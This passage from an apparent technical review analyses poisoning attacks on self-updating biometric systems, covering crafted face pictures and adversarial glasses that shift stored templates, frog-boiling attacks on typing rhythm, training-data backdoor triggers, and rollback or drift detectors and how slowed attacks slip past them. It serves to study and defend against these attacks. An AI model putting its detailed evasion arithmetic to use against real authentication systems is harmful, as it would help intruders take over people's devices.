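In the test without an attacker, most people's templates never changed, because none of their own pictures reached the update threshold. This result gets only one sentence in the paper but deserves more attention, because the attack pictures reached the threshold every time. For most users, the strict threshold therefore blocked updates from their own pictures while still allowing updates from an attacker's.

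This can happen because an ordinary photograph differs from a person's average face in many ways at once, such as lighting, expression and head angle, and each difference adds to the distance. Suppose a genuine picture differs by half an update radius in each of nine unrelated ways. Its total distance is √(9 × 0.5²), or 1.5 radii, so the system won't learn from it. The attack picture is the victim's average face with a little of the attacker's mixed in. It differs in only one way, so the attacker can use the entire permitted distance to move the template towards himself.

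A false accept rate of 0% is also little evidence that the system would reject an attack picture. Biggio and colleagues set the threshold using ordinary pictures of other people, all of which it rejected. At the beginning of an attack, it would generally reject the attacker's undisguised face too. But the attack picture is mostly the victim's face, and they used no pictures like it to set the threshold.

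A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem, because it limits the length of each step but not the number of steps. The system still compares each picture with a template that the previous ones have already moved. Halving the update radius only doubles the number of pictures needed under a finite window, though it more than doubles the number under an infinite one. The smaller radius also excludes even more genuine pictures.

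Those genuine pictures would have helped the defence by pulling the template back. The experiments left this effect out because the victims never logged in during an attack, although Biggio and colleagues noted that a mixture of genuine and attack pictures could be studied in the same way. Kloft and Laskov's ceiling of *ν*/(1 − *ν*), where *ν* is the attacker's share of the update data, gives an idea of what would change. An attacker would have to supply a third of the data to hold the template half an update radius from its starting point, where attacker acceptance was 10% to 20%, and half of the data to hold it a full radius away. If an owner unlocked a device fifty times a day and the attacker managed ten attempts, the attacker's share would be a sixth and the template would settle about 0.2 radii away.

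That protection depends on the system learning from the owner's pictures, though, and for most of these 40 people it did not. No matter how often they had logged in, the attacker would have supplied nearly all the pictures that passed the update threshold. The missing logins are a serious gap in the evidence about self-update in general, but they probably made little difference to this system's results.

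### Several templates and an attacker who knows less

The 2012 experiment covered one matcher, one template per person and an attacker with perfect knowledge. Biggio and colleagues relaxed all three conditions in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*, which they presented in Madrid in June 2013. They reported that the attack could also succeed against several templates per person, against different matchers and in more realistic scenarios.

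*Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013), a review from the same group, describes an attack by someone who knows how the system works but has never seen the victim's stored template. He starts with a picture of the victim, perhaps from a social network, and uses it in place of the template to calculate his attack pictures. In the review's example, which involved a single attacker and victim, he needed more pictures than an attacker with perfect knowledge, and the illustrated sequence ends with the fourteenth. In both cases, the system was already accepting the attacker at a high rate halfway through the attack.

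Each template in this example was the average of five pictures, and the system dropped the oldest picture at each update. As in the network detector, this rule speeds up the attack. If the enrolment pictures lie close to their average, five attack pictures move the template by about 1.5 update radii, compared with 1 under average-out.

The attack can start only if the picture from the social network meets the update condition. *Biometric Backdoors* criticises the Cagliari group on this point. The 2013 study assumed that the attacker had found the picture closest to the victim's template among all the test pictures. A real attacker could not choose that picture without many photographs of the victim and some way of ranking them. The 2012 results strengthen the criticism, since for most people none of 40 further webcam pictures reached the update threshold. A strict threshold may therefore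 prevent an attacker who has only an ordinary snapshot from starting the attack.

The attacker may be able to get around this by combining several photographs. Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, a doctoral dissertation from Cagliari, calculates the face that is on average most similar to all the photographs an attacker has collected. In one example, three photographs scored 0.46, 0.52 and 0.56 against the client's stored templates, and the calculated face scored 0.63. Combining photographs removes some of the differences in lighting and expression that keep each one away from the average. Russu used the calculated face to fool a fixed system once, but it would also make a better starting point for poisoning.

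When a system stores a single average template per person, moving it towards the attacker also moves it away from the victim. Roli and colleagues saw the victim's acceptance rate fall quickly, a side effect they say several templates can reduce. Suppose the system instead keeps five separate pictures, accepts anyone who matches one of them, and replaces the most similar picture at each update. An attacker can then convert one picture step by step while the other four still match the owner. Each replacement also moves the converted picture by a full update radius instead of a fifth of one, as in the number-line example.

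Storing several templates can keep the owner from being locked out, but it can also make an attack harder to notice. *Biometric Backdoors* points out that victims who are locked out will probably enrol again, which erases the attacker's work. An attacker who wants lasting access therefore needs the owner's face to keep working. Several templates help him unless the system also protects them from replacement or requires a new face to match more than one.

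### Printed faces

Biggio and colleagues suggested that the attacker could get the calculated pictures into the system by printing them on paper and holding them up to the camera, which was already a well-known way to fool face recognition. Principal component analysis makes the pictures easy to produce, because software can turn a point in the reduced space back into an image of a face. However, the 2012 paper reports a simulation and no trial with actual prints.

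A printed attack picture held up to a webcam is subject to the same changes in lighting and angle as a real face, as well as defects of the paper and ink. These all add to its distance from the template. If they alone exceed the update radius, the attack fails. If they come to 0.8 of the radius, the attacker has 0.6 left for movement towards his own face (because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), and a takeover that took 10 pictures in the simulation takes about 17. A very strict threshold might therefore have stopped printed attack pictures, but only by preventing almost all updates, as it did with the owners' pictures. A threshold loose enough to learn from ordinary photographs would let a careful attacker through.

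*Biometric Backdoors* raises a more basic objection. Many face recognition systems include a liveness check, which looks for signs such as blinking to tell a real face from a picture. If the attacker can get arbitrary printed images past that check, he doesn't need a complicated poisoning attack, because he can get in at once by holding up a photograph of the victim.

This objection is convincing for a phone that its owner has left on a table. It is weaker where an attacker can use a print unobserved for a short time but must later pass a guard, who would notice somebody holding up a photograph. Poisoning would let the attacker walk in with his own face. A liveness check that rejects prints would still stop this form of the attack before it changed anything, and Russu lists liveness detection as a defence against both poisoning and ordinary spoofing.

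The Cagliari studies also ignored refused attempts. An attacker with perfect knowledge never has a picture refused, but one who guesses at the template or uses imperfect prints will have some refused. Some devices ask for a PIN after a few failures in a row, and *Biometric Backdoors* treats such a limit as a normal part of a system's security.

All the detailed figures so far come from principal component analysis, a method that deep neural networks now far outperform. The formulas need only an average and a radius, so they also apply to a network's features. But the figure of 10 to 20 pictures does not carry over, because it depends on how far apart two people's features are compared with the update radius, and on whether an attacker can produce a real face with the features he has calculated. *Biometric Backdoors*, a later paper from Oxford, tested this on deep networks.

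### Undoing a run of updates

A rule that examines several updates together can detect a shift in the template that a threshold on single pictures misses. Biggio and colleagues included such a defence in their 2015 review of biometric security, and Russu, a co-author, describes it in his dissertation as template sanitisation.

The system stores the template from *k* updates ago and, after each update, checks whether the current template lies inside a sphere centred on that older version. If it does, the system moves the centre forward by one update. If not, the system restores the older version and can also alert an administrator. The idea is that genuine updates push the template in varying directions and partly cancel out, while an attacker's updates all push it the same way.

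The sphere has to be small enough for an attack to leave it. An attack at full speed moves the template by *r*/*n* per update, so the radius of the sphere must be less than *k* · *r*/*n*. With *n* = 5 and *k* = 4, that limit is 0.8*r*. Four genuine updates of the same size in unrelated directions would move the template by only about 0.4*r*, because the lengths of perpendicular steps combine by Pythagoras' theorem. A sphere with a radius of 0.5*r* would therefore contain the genuine updates but not the attack.

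Russu tested the defence on one attacker and one victim. The simulation began with five ordinary attempts, three by the client and two by impostors, which had little effect on the error rates. The poisoning that followed succeeded when there was no sanitisation. With sanitisation, the system detected the attack after four updates and restored an earlier template, and the error rates stayed close to normal. This shows that the mechanism works against an attacker who poisons the template as fast as possible and doesn't know about the defence. The dissertation doesn't report how often the system would undo honest users' updates, which could not be estimated from a single pair.

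Russu acknowledges that an attacker can avoid detection by using pictures closer to the current template, but argues that this would take significantly more pictures. To stay inside the sphere, the attacker must spread a movement of 0.5 update radii over four updates, or 0.125 per update instead of 0.2, so a takeover that needed 10 pictures now needs 16. Because the sphere moves with the template, it limits the attacker's speed but not the total distance. A sphere fixed around the original enrolment data would also limit the distance, but it would have the same drawback as Bose and colleagues' fixed gate.

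The assumption about genuine updates is also doubtful. Somebody who grows a beard or starts wearing glasses looks different in the same way in every later picture. *Biometric Backdoors* notes that ordinary changes can push a template consistently in one direction, as an attack does. If sanitisation undoes these updates, the owner's next few logins will repeat them and the system will undo them again, so it will never learn the new face.

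How often this happens depends on the size of the sphere. Unlike an attacker's pictures, the owner's pictures stop shifting once the beard has grown, so each update moves the template less than the last. With *n* = 5 under average-out, four updates cover 59% of the change. A sphere with a radius of 0.5 would therefore undo the updates only if the beard had shifted the owner's pictures by more than about 0.85 update radii. Pictures shifted by more than 1 update radius would not have passed the update threshold anyway. Other variation between pictures blurs these limits, but at this setting the defence would still accept many ordinary changes.

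But at the same setting, it makes the attack only 1.6 times as long. To make the attack ten times as long, the designer would have to shrink the sphere to 0.08 update radii. The system would then undo any lasting change larger than about 0.14 update radii, so a single genuine picture near the edge of the update radius would trigger a rollback, because it moves the template by 0.2.

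## Typing-rhythm recognition and slow poisoning

Russu's rollback defence treats steady movement in one direction as a sign of an attack. Such movement is normal in typing, because people's rhythm keeps changing as they practise.

### Recognising people by how they type

Keystroke dynamics means recognizing people by the timing of their key presses. It is usually a second check on a password, so a thief needs to match the owner's typing rhythm as well as know the text. Software records when each key is pressed and released, then calculates how long the typist holds each key and how long they take to move to the next. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, turn a password of *n* characters into 6*n* − 6 such timings, or 54 for ten characters.

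A simple matcher's template stores the average of each number over the enrolment samples and the amount that number usually varies. The matcher takes a new sample's difference from each average, divides it by the usual variation, and adds up the results. New samples can change both the stored averages and the stored variations.

A person's typing rhythm changes faster than their face because typing is a habit. Practice, fatigue and a different keyboard all affect it, some within a day.

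### Eight weeks of ageing

In a paper published in September 2026, Parkinson and colleagues measured this change directly. Once a week for eight weeks, 85 participants typed each of 40 passwords, 6 to 12 characters long, four times. The researchers used four matchers to compare templates from one week with samples from the same or a later week. They tested only on people whose data was not used in training. The table gives the equal error rates in per cent.

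| Weeks between template and sample | Transformer network | Boosted decision trees | Simple distance matcher | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 21.0 | 27.2 |
| 1 | 18.4 | 20.6 | 24.2 | 29.0 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 22.1 | 25.7 | 30.5 |
| 3 | 21.4 | 23.5 | 27.0 | 32.1 |
| 4 | 22.6 | 24.5 | 28.3 | 33.4 |
| 5 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| 6 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 30.7 | 35.2 |
| 7 | 25.5 | 27.0 | 33.1 | 37.1 |

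Errors rose every week for every matcher. About a third of the Transformer's increase came in the first week, which suggests that ordinary variation between sittings accounts for part of it. After that, its error rate grew by about 1.2 percentage points a week. Commercial face matching, by comparison, barely changed in a year.

A shortage of enrolment data doesn't explain the rise. With each template built from a single session, the Transformer's error rate still rose from 16.2% to 26.7%. Practice is harder to rule out as a cause. The study lasted eight weeks, so a seven-week gap can only start in the first week, when the passwords were new to everyone, while the same-week comparisons come from all eight weeks. A template made after a month of practice might age more slowly.

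The study also retuned the threshold for every gap, so the figures measure how well the matchers could separate people. A product with one fixed threshold would make a different mix of errors. None of the four matchers would have been much use on its own, because even the best rejected 79.7% of genuine samples when the false accept rate was held at 1%.

All four matchers lost between 9.8 and 12.1 points over seven weeks, so choosing a different one doesn't avoid the problem. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the most accurate matcher and scheduling re-enrolment to manage ageing.

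### Growing and sliding windows

Updating the template during use would spare people the repeated enrolments. Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi (2012), in *Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems*, compared the usual ways to do this. Keystroke researchers call an infinite window a growing window, and a finite window that drops the oldest sample a sliding window. The paper also proposes a hybrid that keeps one template of each kind and averages their scores.

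The main test used recordings of 51 people who each typed the password ".tie5Roanl" 400 times over eight sessions. The first session's 50 samples formed the template. In later sessions, 30% of the samples came from other people, and the system learned from any sample that passed an update threshold stricter than the access threshold.

Without updates, false rejects fell over the sessions as people got used to the password, but false accepts rose because the other people were learning to type it too. An old typing template can therefore become less secure without inconveniencing its owner, at least when everyone practises the same password.

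Every update scheme had a lower equal error rate than no updates. The hybrid ranked first, the sliding window second and the growing window sixth of nine. Giot and colleagues rank the schemes instead of tabulating their error rates, so the size of the gains is unclear. Of the update schemes, the sliding window learned from the fewest impostor samples but missed the most genuine ones. The growing window missed fewer genuine samples but learned from more impostor samples.

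That seems to contradict Kloft and Laskov's finding that an infinite window is safer. The likely explanation is the measure of spread. In a matcher used by Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi (2013), in *A New Protocol to Evaluate the Resistance of Template Update Systems*, a timing with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* counts as a match if it lies roughly between

*m* · (0.95 − *s*/*m*) and *m* · (1.05 + *s*/*m*).

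If someone holds a key for 100 milliseconds on average with a standard deviation of 20, the matcher accepts anything from 75 to 125. With a standard deviation of 40, it accepts 55 to 145. A growing window keeps the user's unpractised early samples alongside the practised ones, so the standard deviation stays large and the matcher accepts more strangers. Kloft and Laskov's result holds only for a fixed radius, and here the accepted range varies with the standard deviation.

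A third kind of scheme also learns from impostor samples. Pisani and colleagues proposed one, Enhanced Template Update, in 2016, which Parkinson and colleagues mention without giving its accuracy. Examples of other people's typing can help a classifier distinguish the owner's rhythm from theirs. But if the classifier itself labels the samples, any of the owner's that it mislabels as an impostor's will train it to reject the owner, and an attacker could try to cause such mistakes.

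Gains from updating templates are hard to compare between studies. Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi (2012) show in *Performance Evaluation of Biometric Template Update* that the same scores can make a system look stable or unstable, because some researchers report each session's error rate and others average it with the rates from all earlier sessions. If the rate rises from 10% to 14%, 18% and then 22% over four sessions, the running average rises only from 10% to 16%. The order of the samples also matters. If all the genuine samples come first, the template has already adapted to its owner by the time an impostor appears.

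### How strict the update threshold should be

In the 2013 study, Giot and colleagues tested the hybrid scheme with impostors supplying between 30% and 80% of the samples. They kept the number of genuine samples constant and added impostor samples, so the template always had the same opportunity to adapt to its owner. They set the permissive update threshold at the equal error rate on the enrolment data, and the strict one at a false accept rate of 1%.

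With the permissive threshold and no more than half the samples from impostors, the system learned from under 10% of the impostor samples and missed under 26% of the genuine ones. Its equal error rate was far lower than without updates. When impostors supplied more than half the samples, the error rate rose from session to session but stayed below that of a fixed template. The strict threshold let in only about one impostor sample in a thousand, whatever the share of impostor samples. But it also missed more than 84% of the genuine samples, so the system learned little and was only somewhat more accurate than without updates.

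These impostors typed normally, without trying to deceive the system. A strict threshold may do less against an attacker who crafts his samples to pass. Suppose the owner logs in ten times for each attack sample, and the template stores an average. The system updates the template from at least 7.4 of the ten logins with the permissive threshold and at most 1.6 with the strict one. By Kloft and Laskov's formula, the attacker can hold the template about 0.14 update radii from its starting point with the permissive threshold and 0.63 with the strict one. The strict threshold therefore helps only if its radius is less than about a fifth of the permissive one.

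### A drift model with a trust anchor

A more recent approach adjusts part of a neural network instead of replacing stored samples. Dibya, Minar and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication*, published in October. They train a network on typing data, freeze it, and attach an adapter, a small component with 512 adjustable numbers. The software maintains ten versions of the adapter and improves them over ten generations, selecting by the score

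separation − *λ* · (distance from the trust anchor).

Separation is the average distance of impostor samples minus the average distance of genuine samples. The trust anchor is a reference version of the adapter, and *λ* sets the penalty for moving away from it. The penalty is meant to stop an impostor from slowly retraining the system.

The data came from 133 people who typed "greyc laboratory" over 110 days. Two thirds of them changed their typing speed significantly in that time. The researchers tested on the last 60% of each person's sessions and reported an equal error rate of 3.77%, compared with 8.09% before they tuned the adapter.

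That figure is doubtful because elsewhere the paper gives a false accept rate of 4.99% and a false reject rate of 11.74% for the same system, and the equal error rate would have to lie between them. Another reason for doubt is that the day of the week was the most informative of the 231 inputs, with the hour of the day in sixth place. Dibya and colleagues suggest that people type differently on Mondays and Fridays. But volunteers may have come to the laboratory on the same day each week, in which case the network partly learned when they came.

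The results also give little evidence about drift. A simple matcher without updates stayed near 18.5% for 90 days on the same data, so the gain probably comes from a better network rather than from tracking people's changes. The researchers tested the system only on ordinary impostors, so the trust anchor's effect on a slow attack is unknown. If an attacker's samples pass as genuine, the separation term favours adapters that bring them closer. A large *λ* would resist this and real change equally.

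### The frog-boiling attack

Frog-boiling is named after the fable of a frog that stays in a pot because the water heats up so slowly. Wang, Serwadda and colleagues (2012), in *Transforming animals in a cyber-behavioral biometric menagerie with Frog-Boiling attacks*, applied this kind of attack to typing templates. Using a public collection of typing samples, they attacked several of the most accurate matchers of the time, including some that combined other matchers' scores.

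The attacker in this study generates artificial keyboard events, so he controls the timing of every press and release. He starts with a rhythm similar to the victim's and gradually changes it towards a target template. The system learns from each sample it accepts, so its stored template also moves towards the target. The attacker therefore needs the password, a good record of how the victim types it, and a way to feed events into the computer. Malicious software that logs keystrokes with their times could supply the first two.

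Before the attack, the matchers' equal error rates were between 9.9% and 18.9%. Afterwards they were between 19.1% and 63.6%, depending on the target template.

One successful impostor among many would barely change an error rate, so the poisoned templates must have matched their owners badly, matched other people well, or both. Wang and colleagues describe this using the biometric menagerie, which labels users as animals according to how a system performs on them. Goats, for example, are users the system often rejects, and lambs are users whom others easily imitate. The attack made the matchers perform badly on whole groups of users they had previously handled well.

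The position of the target probably explains the wide range. A target close to the victim's own rhythm does limited harm. If the target is unusual, the template ends up far from both the victim and everyone else, and the matcher's error rate is around 50%, little better than guessing. A target near the middle of the population does the most harm, because most people then match the template better than its owner does. Only in that case would the error rate go well above 50%.

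During the attack, the spread of the stored samples can grow, which can make the matcher accept more people. Suppose the victim holds a key for an average of 100 milliseconds and the attack's target is 160, both with a standard deviation of 20. When half the stored samples come from the victim and half from the end of the attack, their mean is 130 and their standard deviation is 36. The matcher from the 2013 study would then accept anything from about 87 to 173 milliseconds, which includes the usual timing of both people and of anyone in between.

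Giot and colleagues consider the attack realistic but the measured harm exaggerated, because the system learned from every sample it accepted. A stricter update threshold would have slowed the attack. In the Cagliari experiments on faces, however, crafted samples passed a very strict threshold every time, and typing is easier to forge than a face because a program can produce almost exactly the timings the attacker wants. Giot and colleagues agree that update systems need more protection against frog-boiling. They recommend a liveness check to exclude artificial samples, but describe liveness checking for typing as an unsolved problem.

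An attacker who can imitate the victim this well can already log in, so he needs another reason to poison the template. He may want to type the password himself later, on a machine where he can't run his software. He may also want to lock the victim out or weaken the check for everybody, and the equal error rates show that the attack achieves this.

### Telling drift from an attack

Limiting how fast a template may move is an obvious defence against gradual poisoning. The limit must be at least as high as the rate at which the owner's typing might change, or the system will start rejecting the owner. An attacker can then move the template at that rate in any direction. If the target is as far away as the owner's typing could drift in two months, the attack takes two months. A similar limit in face recognition could delay an attacker for decades, because adult faces change so slowly (leaving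 aside beards and glasses), but in typing recognition the delay is only weeks or months.

People's typing rhythms also overlap. If genuine and impostor scores both follow bell curves of equal width, the Transformer's error rates imply that a random stranger's sample fits the template better than the owner's in about 7% of comparisons within the same week and about 18% after seven weeks. A single sample that has moved towards somebody else's rhythm is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

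The direction in which a template moves might be more informative, since practice should make typing faster and more regular. A system could allow changes of that kind and flag others. But Giot and colleagues' fixed templates produced more false accepts as everyone practised, so people who learn the same password may come to type it more alike. An attacker moving the template towards a practised typist's rhythm would also make it faster and more regular.

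Wang's (2020) dissertation develops the frog-boiling attack further and proposes detecting it from the correlation between successive update samples. Samples that follow a planned path resemble their neighbours more than independent attempts do. But an owner whose typing is improving also produces a trend, and Wang's attack adds random variation to its small steps, which lowers the correlation. As with Russu's sphere, a more sensitive detector catches slower attacks but also blocks more genuine learning.

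None of these tests establishes who was typing. Supervised re-enrolment does, because someone checks the person's identity first, and it also limits how long a poisoned template can last. Parkinson and colleagues' results suggest that, with the best matcher, enrolling every week would keep the error rate near 18%, while waiting seven weeks would let it reach 25.5%. A weekly appointment is hard to justify for a check that still makes so many mistakes. This may be why Subash, Song and colleagues, in *Adaptability of current keystroke and mouse behavioral biometric systems*, conclude that current methods cannot adapt to changing behaviour. The hybrid scheme's results show that this conclusion is too sweeping for ordinary use, but it is fair for systems that must also resist a patient attacker.

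### Poisoning the network that users share

Re-enrolling a user does not help if the attacker has poisoned the network that turns everyone's behaviour into numbers. Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues simulated such an attack in *Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems* (2026), using recordings of 51 people typing, reading, browsing pictures and tapping on phones. The attacker, who can alter a small part of the training data, inserts a fixed signal near the end of other people's recordings and labels them as the victim's. The network learns to associate the signal, called a trigger, with the victim.

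This attack happens before the victim's template exists and doesn't require a series of small steps. Instead, the attacker must reproduce the trigger whenever he wants to get in. An anchor doesn't help, because the same poisoned network processes the original enrolment data. The developer has to retrain the network to remove the fault.

The poisoned networks accepted between 25% and 48% of recordings with the trigger, depending on the task and the type of network. But they also accepted between 23% and 40% of impostors without it, compared with between 16% and 33% before the attack. For typing, the trigger raised acceptance from 24% to 29% with one network and from 27% to 35% with the other. In the picture-browsing task, recordings with the trigger were accepted less often than those of ordinary impostors. Much of the harm therefore came from the networks becoming less accurate overall.

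Some designs could combine the two kinds of poisoning. Dibya and colleagues suggest that future systems might update adapters on each user's device and send the changes to a shared model. A slow attack on one person's typing could then affect the model everyone uses.

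## The Oxford attack on deep face recognition

An attacker who can't reach the shared network can still poison the much simpler classifier that compares the network's output with the stored template. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium were the first to try this on a deep face recognition network.

In *Fishy Faces*, Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues (2018) attacked a system that used FaceNet to extract features and a support vector machine to make the decision. This type of classifier learns a boundary between groups of points, or between one group and everything else. The researchers added a single crafted image to the classifier's training data. In the most successful attacks, the system then got more than half of its decisions wrong.

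*Exploring poisoning attacks against a face recognition system* (Garofalo, 2018), a master's thesis on the same attack, shows that the attack's effect depends heavily on the classifier. One version learned to tell two people apart from 15 pictures of each, and a single crafted image caused at most 10 errors on about 265 test pictures (4%). The other version learned only from one person's pictures, as a phone has to. The thesis reports a fall in accuracy of about 45%, which must come from this second version.

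Garofalo's attacker knows every training image and setting, and the system accepts the image he adds without testing it against an update threshold. He also aims to cause as many errors as possible, including rejections of the owner, but an owner whose phone was wrong half the time would soon enrol again.

### An attacker with one photograph

In *Biometric Backdoors*, Giulio Lovisotto, Simon Eberz and Ivan Martinovic at the University of Oxford assumed a much weaker attacker. The attacker has one photograph of the victim, perhaps from social media, which only has to be good enough for the system to accept. He can stand in front of the camera but can't reach the data behind it, so he can't see the template or feed in an image file. In the main test, though, he knows the network, the matching rule and the threshold.

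The attacker wants the phone to accept his own bare face from then on, while still accepting the owner's so that the owner has no reason to enrol again. He also wants few refusals, because a phone may demand a passcode after several in a row.

The system used the same threshold for access and for updates, so every sample that entered the template also unlocked the phone. The Oxford group had criticized the Cagliari attack on the grounds that anyone who can get a printed face past the camera has no need to poison the template. A milder form of that objection applies to their own attack, because someone who wants to read a phone's messages once could stop after the first accepted attempt. Poisoning is useful to someone who wants to keep unlocking the phone for months without a disguise, such as a colleague or a partner.

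### Glasses that were never worn

The attacker's disguise was a pair of glasses with a coloured frame, which earlier research had shown can make a network mistake the wearer for somebody else. Impersonation only requires the wearer's features to fall somewhere inside the acceptance radius, but for poisoning they should fall just inside its edge, on the attacker's side, as in the earlier attacks. After each update, the attacker needs a new frame that disguises him slightly less. Each frame also had to work across many photographs of him and use printable colours. On average, the frames covered 8.59% of the picture.

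The attacker can't see the boundary between accepted and rejected samples, so he estimates it by practising on photographs of other people. This works well because networks tend to keep different people at similar distances from one another. With ten practice pairs, the system accepted 79% to 83% of the samples chosen this way, depending on the network. When the system rejected a sample, the attacker tried another that was closer to the victim's face.

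Lovisotto and colleagues tested the attack only in software, overlaying the frames on existing photographs, and nobody wore a printed pair. Wearing real glasses would have one advantage over presenting a printed picture, since a liveness check would find a living person, but it would also introduce new sources of error. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to defeat face recognition, describes methods that have to correct for the colour errors of printers and cameras, for stickers that bend on the skin and for changing light. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that attacks with make-up have proved hard to transfer to the real world. Those attacks need only one success each, whereas a poisoner must control where every sample lands, as the Oxford group acknowledges.

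The simulation was also lenient in counting a pair of glasses as accepted if at least half of the attacker's photographs passed with them on, and then adding one of the photographs that had passed. A real attacker whose glasses worked six times in ten would be refused the other four times. The published success rates therefore assume that the glasses print perfectly and that the camera happens to take a photograph that passes.

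### A thousand pairs of attacker and victim

The photographs showed 500 people from VGGFace2, a public collection. The researchers used 100 people to set the thresholds, divided the other 400 equally into attackers and victims, and drew 1,000 attacker-victim pairs at random. They built each victim's template from ten pictures.

The researchers tested three networks, FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, each with three matching rules. The mean-based rule measures a new sample's distance from the average of the template. The nearest-sample rule measures its distance from the closest stored sample. The third rule is a support vector machine trained on the owner's samples alone. In each case the system used self-update with an infinite window. They considered this similar to Apple's Face ID, a comparison the next section examines.

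They also varied the weight of each stored sample, using equal weights or recent weighting, in which newer samples count for more. A designer might want recent weighting because faces change.

An attack counted as successful if the system accepted at least half of the photographs of the attacker without glasses. The table gives the share of successful attacks with FaceNet. According to the paper, the results take failed attempts into account.

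| Matching rule | Weighting | After 1 injection | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-based | equal | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| Mean-based | recent | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| Nearest-sample | equal | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| Nearest-sample | recent | 86% | 97% | 97% |
| Support vector machine | equal | 6% | 35% | 81% |
| Support vector machine | recent | 10% | 49% | 73% |

The other two networks gave the same ranking in the early stages. With equal weights and the mean-based rule, the success rate after ten injections was 85% for VGG16 and 97% for ResNet-50. With the nearest-sample rule, it reached 98% for VGG16 and 95% for ResNet-50 after three injections.

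The owners' false reject rates barely changed, so they would have noticed almost nothing. But in the Cagliari group's 2013 study, the owner's false reject rate exceeded 40% after five attack pictures. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the difference to the infinite window, which never removes the owner's pictures, and to the larger enrolment set. Their published error curves cover only equal weights. Giving recent pictures more weight makes the owner's enrolment pictures count for less and less, so it might well produce more false rejects.

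The thresholds make the attack look easier than it would be on a good phone. The researchers set them at the equal error rate, which was between 0.9% and 3.0%, so the systems accepted about one to three strangers in every hundred. The commercial matcher that Schulz and colleagues tested accepted only about four in a million. A stricter threshold would lengthen the attack. The networks are also old; Lovisotto and Eberz date the software to about 2018 in the notes to their published code.

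### Why the matching rule matters so much

The difference between the mean-based and nearest-sample rules follows from the geometry of the features. FaceNet scales its output so that every face is a point on a sphere of radius 1. Unrelated faces lie roughly at right angles to each other as seen from the centre, so they are about √2 (1.41) apart. The acceptance radius was 0.90 for the nearest-sample rule and 0.96 for the mean-based one.

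Suppose the attacker presents a sample halfway between the victim's face and his own, about 0.77 from each. Under the nearest-sample rule, the system accepts it, because 0.77 is less than 0.90. Once the system has stored that sample, the attacker's bare face is only 0.77 from a stored sample, so the system accepts it too, after a single injection. In the experiment, many pairs needed two or three injections, presumably because people's photographs were scattered around their average and the samples with glasses weren't exactly halfway between the two faces. After two injections, the system accepted over 90% of the attacker's own photographs on average.

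Under the mean-based rule, the same halfway sample joins ten enrolment pictures and moves the average by only an eleventh of the way towards itself. The attacker's distance from the average falls from 1.41 to about 1.35, still far outside the radius of 0.96. To get in, he has to move the average by about 0.45, or 0.47 radii. Kloft and Laskov's formula for an infinite window gives

1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/17 ≈ 0.51,

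so a typical pair should take about seven injections. That agrees well with the measured success rates of 9% after three and 77% after ten, given how much the calculation simplifies.

By the same formula, if the owner had used the phone long enough to store 1,000 genuine samples, moving the average by 0.47 radii would take about 600 injections instead of seven. Under the nearest-sample rule, the attack would still take only one injection, however long the history, because a single stored sample is enough to let somebody in.

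A stricter threshold helps the nearest-sample rule only a little. With an acceptance radius of 0.6, one sample halfway between the two faces would no longer be close enough to both, but two evenly spaced samples would bridge the gap. Requiring a new face to match several stored samples would also help, but it would reject owners more often when they look different from usual. Someone who wears glasses once a week may have only one or two stored samples with glasses, and the nearest-sample rule is appealing because it needs only one match to accept them.

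An infinite window keeps the owner's pictures, but recent weighting undoes much of that protection by reducing their influence. The researchers used an S-shaped curve that gives the oldest sample a weight of 0.007 and the newest 0.993. If the samples are evenly spaced along that curve, ten injected samples carry about 87% of the total weight against ten enrolment pictures, compared with half under equal weighting. The support vector machine was an exception, because recent weighting helped the attacker at first but left him with a lower success rate after ten injections on all three networks. The paper doesn't explain why.

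### Attackers who don't know the network

In a further test, the attacker designed his glasses on one network and used them against another. Success after ten injections fell to between 5% and 30%, averaging about 14%, compared with about 90% when he knew the target network. Knowing only the target network's architecture helped a little. With two versions of FaceNet trained on different photographs, glasses designed on one succeeded against the other in 9% to 27% of cases, depending on which version they were designed on and the matching rule.

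In 85% of pairs, the attack failed at the start because the attacker never found glasses that the system would accept. In only 2%, the system accepted some samples but the attacker ran out of injections. The difference between matching rules therefore almost disappeared, since a rule that can be defeated with one accepted sample is no weaker than another if the attacker can't get that sample accepted.

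The 14% figure could be too high or too low for a real attack. It could be too high because the attacker still rehearsed on the target system to learn how close he had to get, which would be harder for a stranger to the system. But the glasses were designed for a single network, and Lovisotto and colleagues list known methods for making such disguises work on several, so a real attacker might do better. Keeping the network secret is a fragile defence for a mass-market product, since anyone who extracts it from one phone can use it against every phone of that model.

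A later paper, *LOPA*, extends the idea to fingerprint systems that update themselves. Its poisoning attack makes small changes to the minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. *Comprehensive Survey* (2023), a review of biometric authentication, reports a 42.86% loss of authentication performance from the attack. That could mean that the system refused owners more often, accepted strangers more often, or both, so the figure isn't comparable with the Oxford success rates.

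Other researchers have focused on attacking the network during training. Voth et al. (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that existing training-time attacks perform poorly when a system has to recognise people who were not in its training data, as a phone does, and developed one for that task. Newer physical disguises include 3D-printed masks and patterns projected onto the face. But these are for impersonating someone on the spot, so they don't fill the gap in the Oxford experiment, where nobody tested a set of real disguises through a full series of updates.

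### A detector that compares directions

Kloft and Laskov's safeguard would miss this attack, because the owner's false rejects hardly rise. Lovisotto and colleagues proposed a detector that looks for steady movement, as template sanitisation does, but compares only the directions of successive updates. They tested it on genuine changes as well as attacks, whereas the tests of sanitisation had not shown how often it undoes genuine changes.

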